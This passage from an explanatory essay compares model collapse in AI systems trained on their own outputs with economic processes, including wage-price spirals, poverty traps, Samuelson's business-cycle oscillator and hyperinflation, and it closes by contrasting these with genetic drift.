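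The researchers also estimated the half of the loop that runs from prices to wages. When inflation was one percentage point higher, wage growth in the next period was about 0.6 to 0.7 points higher. Even if firms passed all of that on to prices, the gain would be below one. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is a correlation and does not isolate the effect of prices on wages.

In 22 past episodes that resembled 2021, with falling real wages and flat or falling unemployment, inflation tended to decline while wages caught up. The IMF's *Wage-Price Spiral Risks Still Contained, Latest Data Suggests* (2023) added data up to the third quarter of 2022 and reached the same conclusion.

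We can't tell from these records what wages and prices would do if nobody intervened. After a 1979 episode, for example, the US central bank tightened policy sharply around the time inflation peaked. But the records are a good reason not to infer a spiral from a few bad quarters or, by the same logic, from a few bad generations of a model. Both fields also have a problem with definitions. Alvarez and colleagues found no agreed meaning of "wage-price spiral", and in some earlier research it meant a process that prolongs inflation without necessarily accelerating it.

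### Poverty traps and one large push

A country can be in a poverty trap without getting steadily poorer. Kraay and McKenzie (2014) illustrate this in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* with a country that saves little while it is poor and more once its capital, such as machines and roads, passes a threshold.

Suppose output per person is the square root of capital per person, and wear and population growth reduce capital per person by 10 per cent a year. A country saves 10 per cent of its output if its capital per person is below 4 units and 30 per cent if it is higher. Its capital can then settle at either 1 unit or 9 units, the levels at which savings just replace what is lost. If a country at 1 unit receives a gift of 2 units, its capital rises to 3 and then falls back to 1. A gift of 4 units would raise it to 5, and it would then grow to 9 without further help.

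The threshold has to lie above the poor resting point. If saving increased at 0.8 units, the country would pass the threshold without help and there would be no trap. A country can also stay poor because its only resting point is a poor one, and then even a very large gift has no lasting effect.

Kraay and McKenzie found little evidence of poverty traps in whole countries. The poorest fifth of 110 countries in 1960 grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a year over the next 50 years, slightly more than the 1.9 per cent average for all 110. The household studies they reviewed gave mixed results. Kraay and McKenzie concluded that poverty traps are rare and mostly limited to remote or otherwise disadvantaged areas.

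Later evidence from Bangladesh is stronger, because the charity BRAC moved many households close to a possible threshold at once. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, followed 6,000 very poor households for 11 years. In 2007 BRAC gave a randomly chosen half of them their choice of assets worth about $490, adjusted for local prices, and most chose a cow.

The estimated threshold was $504, counting the gift and what the household already owned. A household therefore needed only about $14 in assets of its own to reach it, perhaps part of a cart or a shed. Households above the threshold tended to acquire more assets and move into better work, while those below it tended to lose what they had gained. The gap between the two groups kept widening over the 11 years.

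BRAC assigned the gifts at random, but the small differences in earlier wealth were not random, so households above the threshold might have been more capable to begin with. Balboni and colleagues checked this among households that had received nothing and found that those with slightly more assets were more likely to lose them. If those households had been more capable, they should have been less likely to. The programme also included training and temporary support, so the result can't be attributed to the cows alone. It is good evidence that some people are in poverty traps, but it does not overturn the finding about countries.

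A closed loop under replacement responds quite differently to a single push. Suppose developers use one batch of human data to restore a lost output to 1 per cent of the training set, then close the loop again. At a temperature of 1, random drift resumes, and the output has a 99 per cent chance of eventually vanishing again. Restoring it to 10 per cent lowers that chance only to 90 per cent, and any share below 100 per cent leaves some risk of loss.

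At a low temperature there is a threshold, but the model settles into a bad state on either side of it. With two outputs, the threshold is an even split. Raising the rarer output's share above half has a lasting effect, but it only changes which output takes over.

Truong and Truong's case of 50 outputs resembles a poverty trap more closely. With 30 per cent fresh data in every round, the model can settle in either a balanced or a collapsed state, and retraining a collapsed model once on human data alone would move it to the balanced state. It would stay there only if every later round still included 30 per cent fresh data, whereas a household that has passed the threshold of a poverty trap can stay out of it without being given more cows.

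Developers who replace their dataset with each generation have to keep adding human data, though they can take common material from an archive. If they accumulate data instead, a single addition of human data stays in the dataset, and at a temperature of 1 it permanently changes the expected shares.

### Why business cycles turn

In 1939 Paul Samuelson published a four-page model of how an economy can swing between boom and slump without any new disturbance. It combines two responses. People spend a fraction $c$ of the previous period's income, and firms invest $b$ dollars for every dollar by which consumer spending has just increased. Vassar College's *The Samuelson Oscillator* derives the resulting equation. With government spending of 1 in each period as the only other spending, income $Y$ follows

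$$Y_t = 1 + c(1+b)\,Y_{t-1} - cb\,Y_{t-2}$$

One of Samuelson's examples has $c = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, which gives $Y_t = 1 + Y_{t-1} - 0.5\,Y_{t-2}$. The table starts with an economy that had no income before the government began to spend.

| Period | Consumer spending | Investment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
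| 5 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.00 |

Income rises past its resting level of 2, falls below it and recovers. The boom ends because investment depends on how fast consumer spending is growing. In period 4 spending grows half as fast as before, so investment halves and income stops rising. In period 5 spending stops growing, so investment drops to zero and income falls. The slump ends because investment starts to recover once spending falls more slowly.

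The term $-0.5\,Y_{t-2}$ expresses this delayed opposition. The length of the swings can be found from solutions in which the departure from 2 is multiplied by the same number $r$ every period, which requires $r^2 - r + 0.5 = 0$, so $r = 0.5 \pm 0.5i$. Multiplying by either number rotates a point in the complex plane by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from zero to about 71 per cent of what it was. The swings therefore repeat every eight periods, each a sixteenth as large as the one before.

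With other values, such as $c = 0.6$ and $b = 2$, the swings get larger. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = 4$ there are no swings, and income eventually almost triples each period, which is a spiral. Vassar College points out that the swings stay the same size only with one exact combination of values, so the model is incomplete as a theory of regular business cycles. To keep the swings going, economists have added outside shocks or limits on how far income can rise and fall.

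A closed training loop has no counterpart to investment. If each round multiplies an output's deviation from its proper share by a positive gain, an output that is too common either stays too common or falls towards its proper share without dropping below it. Chance can push it below that share, but the earlier rise does not cause the later fall. At a temperature of 1, an output's expected share in the next round equals its current share, even if that share has just risen.

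Developers could introduce such swings by correcting their models too late. Suppose an output is 10 percentage points too common and would stay so without correction. For each new generation, the developers cut the output's share by half the excess they measured two generations before. Ignoring sampling error, the excess in successive generations would be 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0 points. The equation is the same as Samuelson's, so it produces the same damped swings of eight periods. However, this loop is no longer closed, because the correction comes from the developers.

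### Foresight, archives and lasting losses

People in an economy act on what they expect. In Kiguel's model, a government that cuts its deficit and adjusts the money supply correctly can stop hyperinflation at once if people understand the new policy, but inflation falls only gradually if they base their expectations on past inflation. Announcing a new policy does not change a training dataset, so someone who knows the temperature, the batch size and the source of the data can predict a simple closed loop much better than an economist can predict prices.

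Foresight can worsen an economic spiral as well as ease it. People who expect hyperinflation get rid of their money early and raise prices sooner. In a closed training loop, foresight can neither speed up the decline nor correct it. It does matter once the loop includes the people around the models, such as writers who stop publishing or companies that buy up human text while it is still available.

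Developers who saved the original data can also train a new first model on an exact copy of it, a remedy that no government has. After a hyperinflation, a reform can stabilise prices, but it can't restore everyone's earlier savings, jobs and contracts. Copying also lets researchers run a training loop hundreds of times and change only the temperature, whereas economists can't rerun Germany in the 1920s with a smaller deficit.

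Without an archive or another outside source, though, a training loop may recover less easily than an economy. Factories and workers idled by a slump can go back to work when demand recovers. Samuelson's model assumes this by letting income rise again as easily as it fell. But once a perfect learner has lost an output, nothing in the loop can bring it back. The difference is smaller in practice, because neural networks that give unseen outputs some probability can occasionally produce them again, and long slumps can permanently destroy firms and skills.

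Hyperinflation and model collapse also end differently. Prices have no upper limit, so hyperinflation can continue until the government changes its policy or people abandon the currency. A single output cannot make up more than 100 per cent of what a model produces, so narrowing stops when no variety is left. This is closer to Fisher's depression, which ends in general bankruptcy. But bankruptcy removes the debts that were causing the harm, and narrowing to a single output does not remove the cause of the collapse.

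### Economics or genetics

Genetic drift is the main rival to these economic comparisons, and for pure sampling error it is much better. It describes the same process, so biologists' formulas give the number of rounds before diversity halves or a rare output vanishes. No economic spiral offers that. Biology also has counterparts for loops that are not neutral:

| Process in training | Closest economic comparison | Closest genetic comparison |
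|---|---|---|
| Chance loss under replacement | None of the three patterns | Genetic drift |
| Low-temperature sampling | Inflation that feeds itself | Selection that favours common variants |
| Regular fresh human data | Aid to a country with only a poor resting point | Migration from a larger population |
| Developers who correct too late | Samuelson's delayed investment | No close match |
| Less public writing because of AI | Myrdal's cumulative decline | No close match |

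Economics is a more useful comparison than genetics where people make choices, because genes do not respond to prices or expectations. It also offers a warning about low sampling temperatures, since under Cagan's condition positive feedback becomes explosive only when the responses are strong enough.

Running a training loop many times could show which comparison fits it. Each run would start with one output at 60 per cent and another at 40, use 1,000 samples per round, and continue until one output has taken over. If only chance changes the shares, the output that began at 40 per cent should take over in about 40 per cent of the runs. If the models sample at a temperature of 0.5, it should almost never take over.
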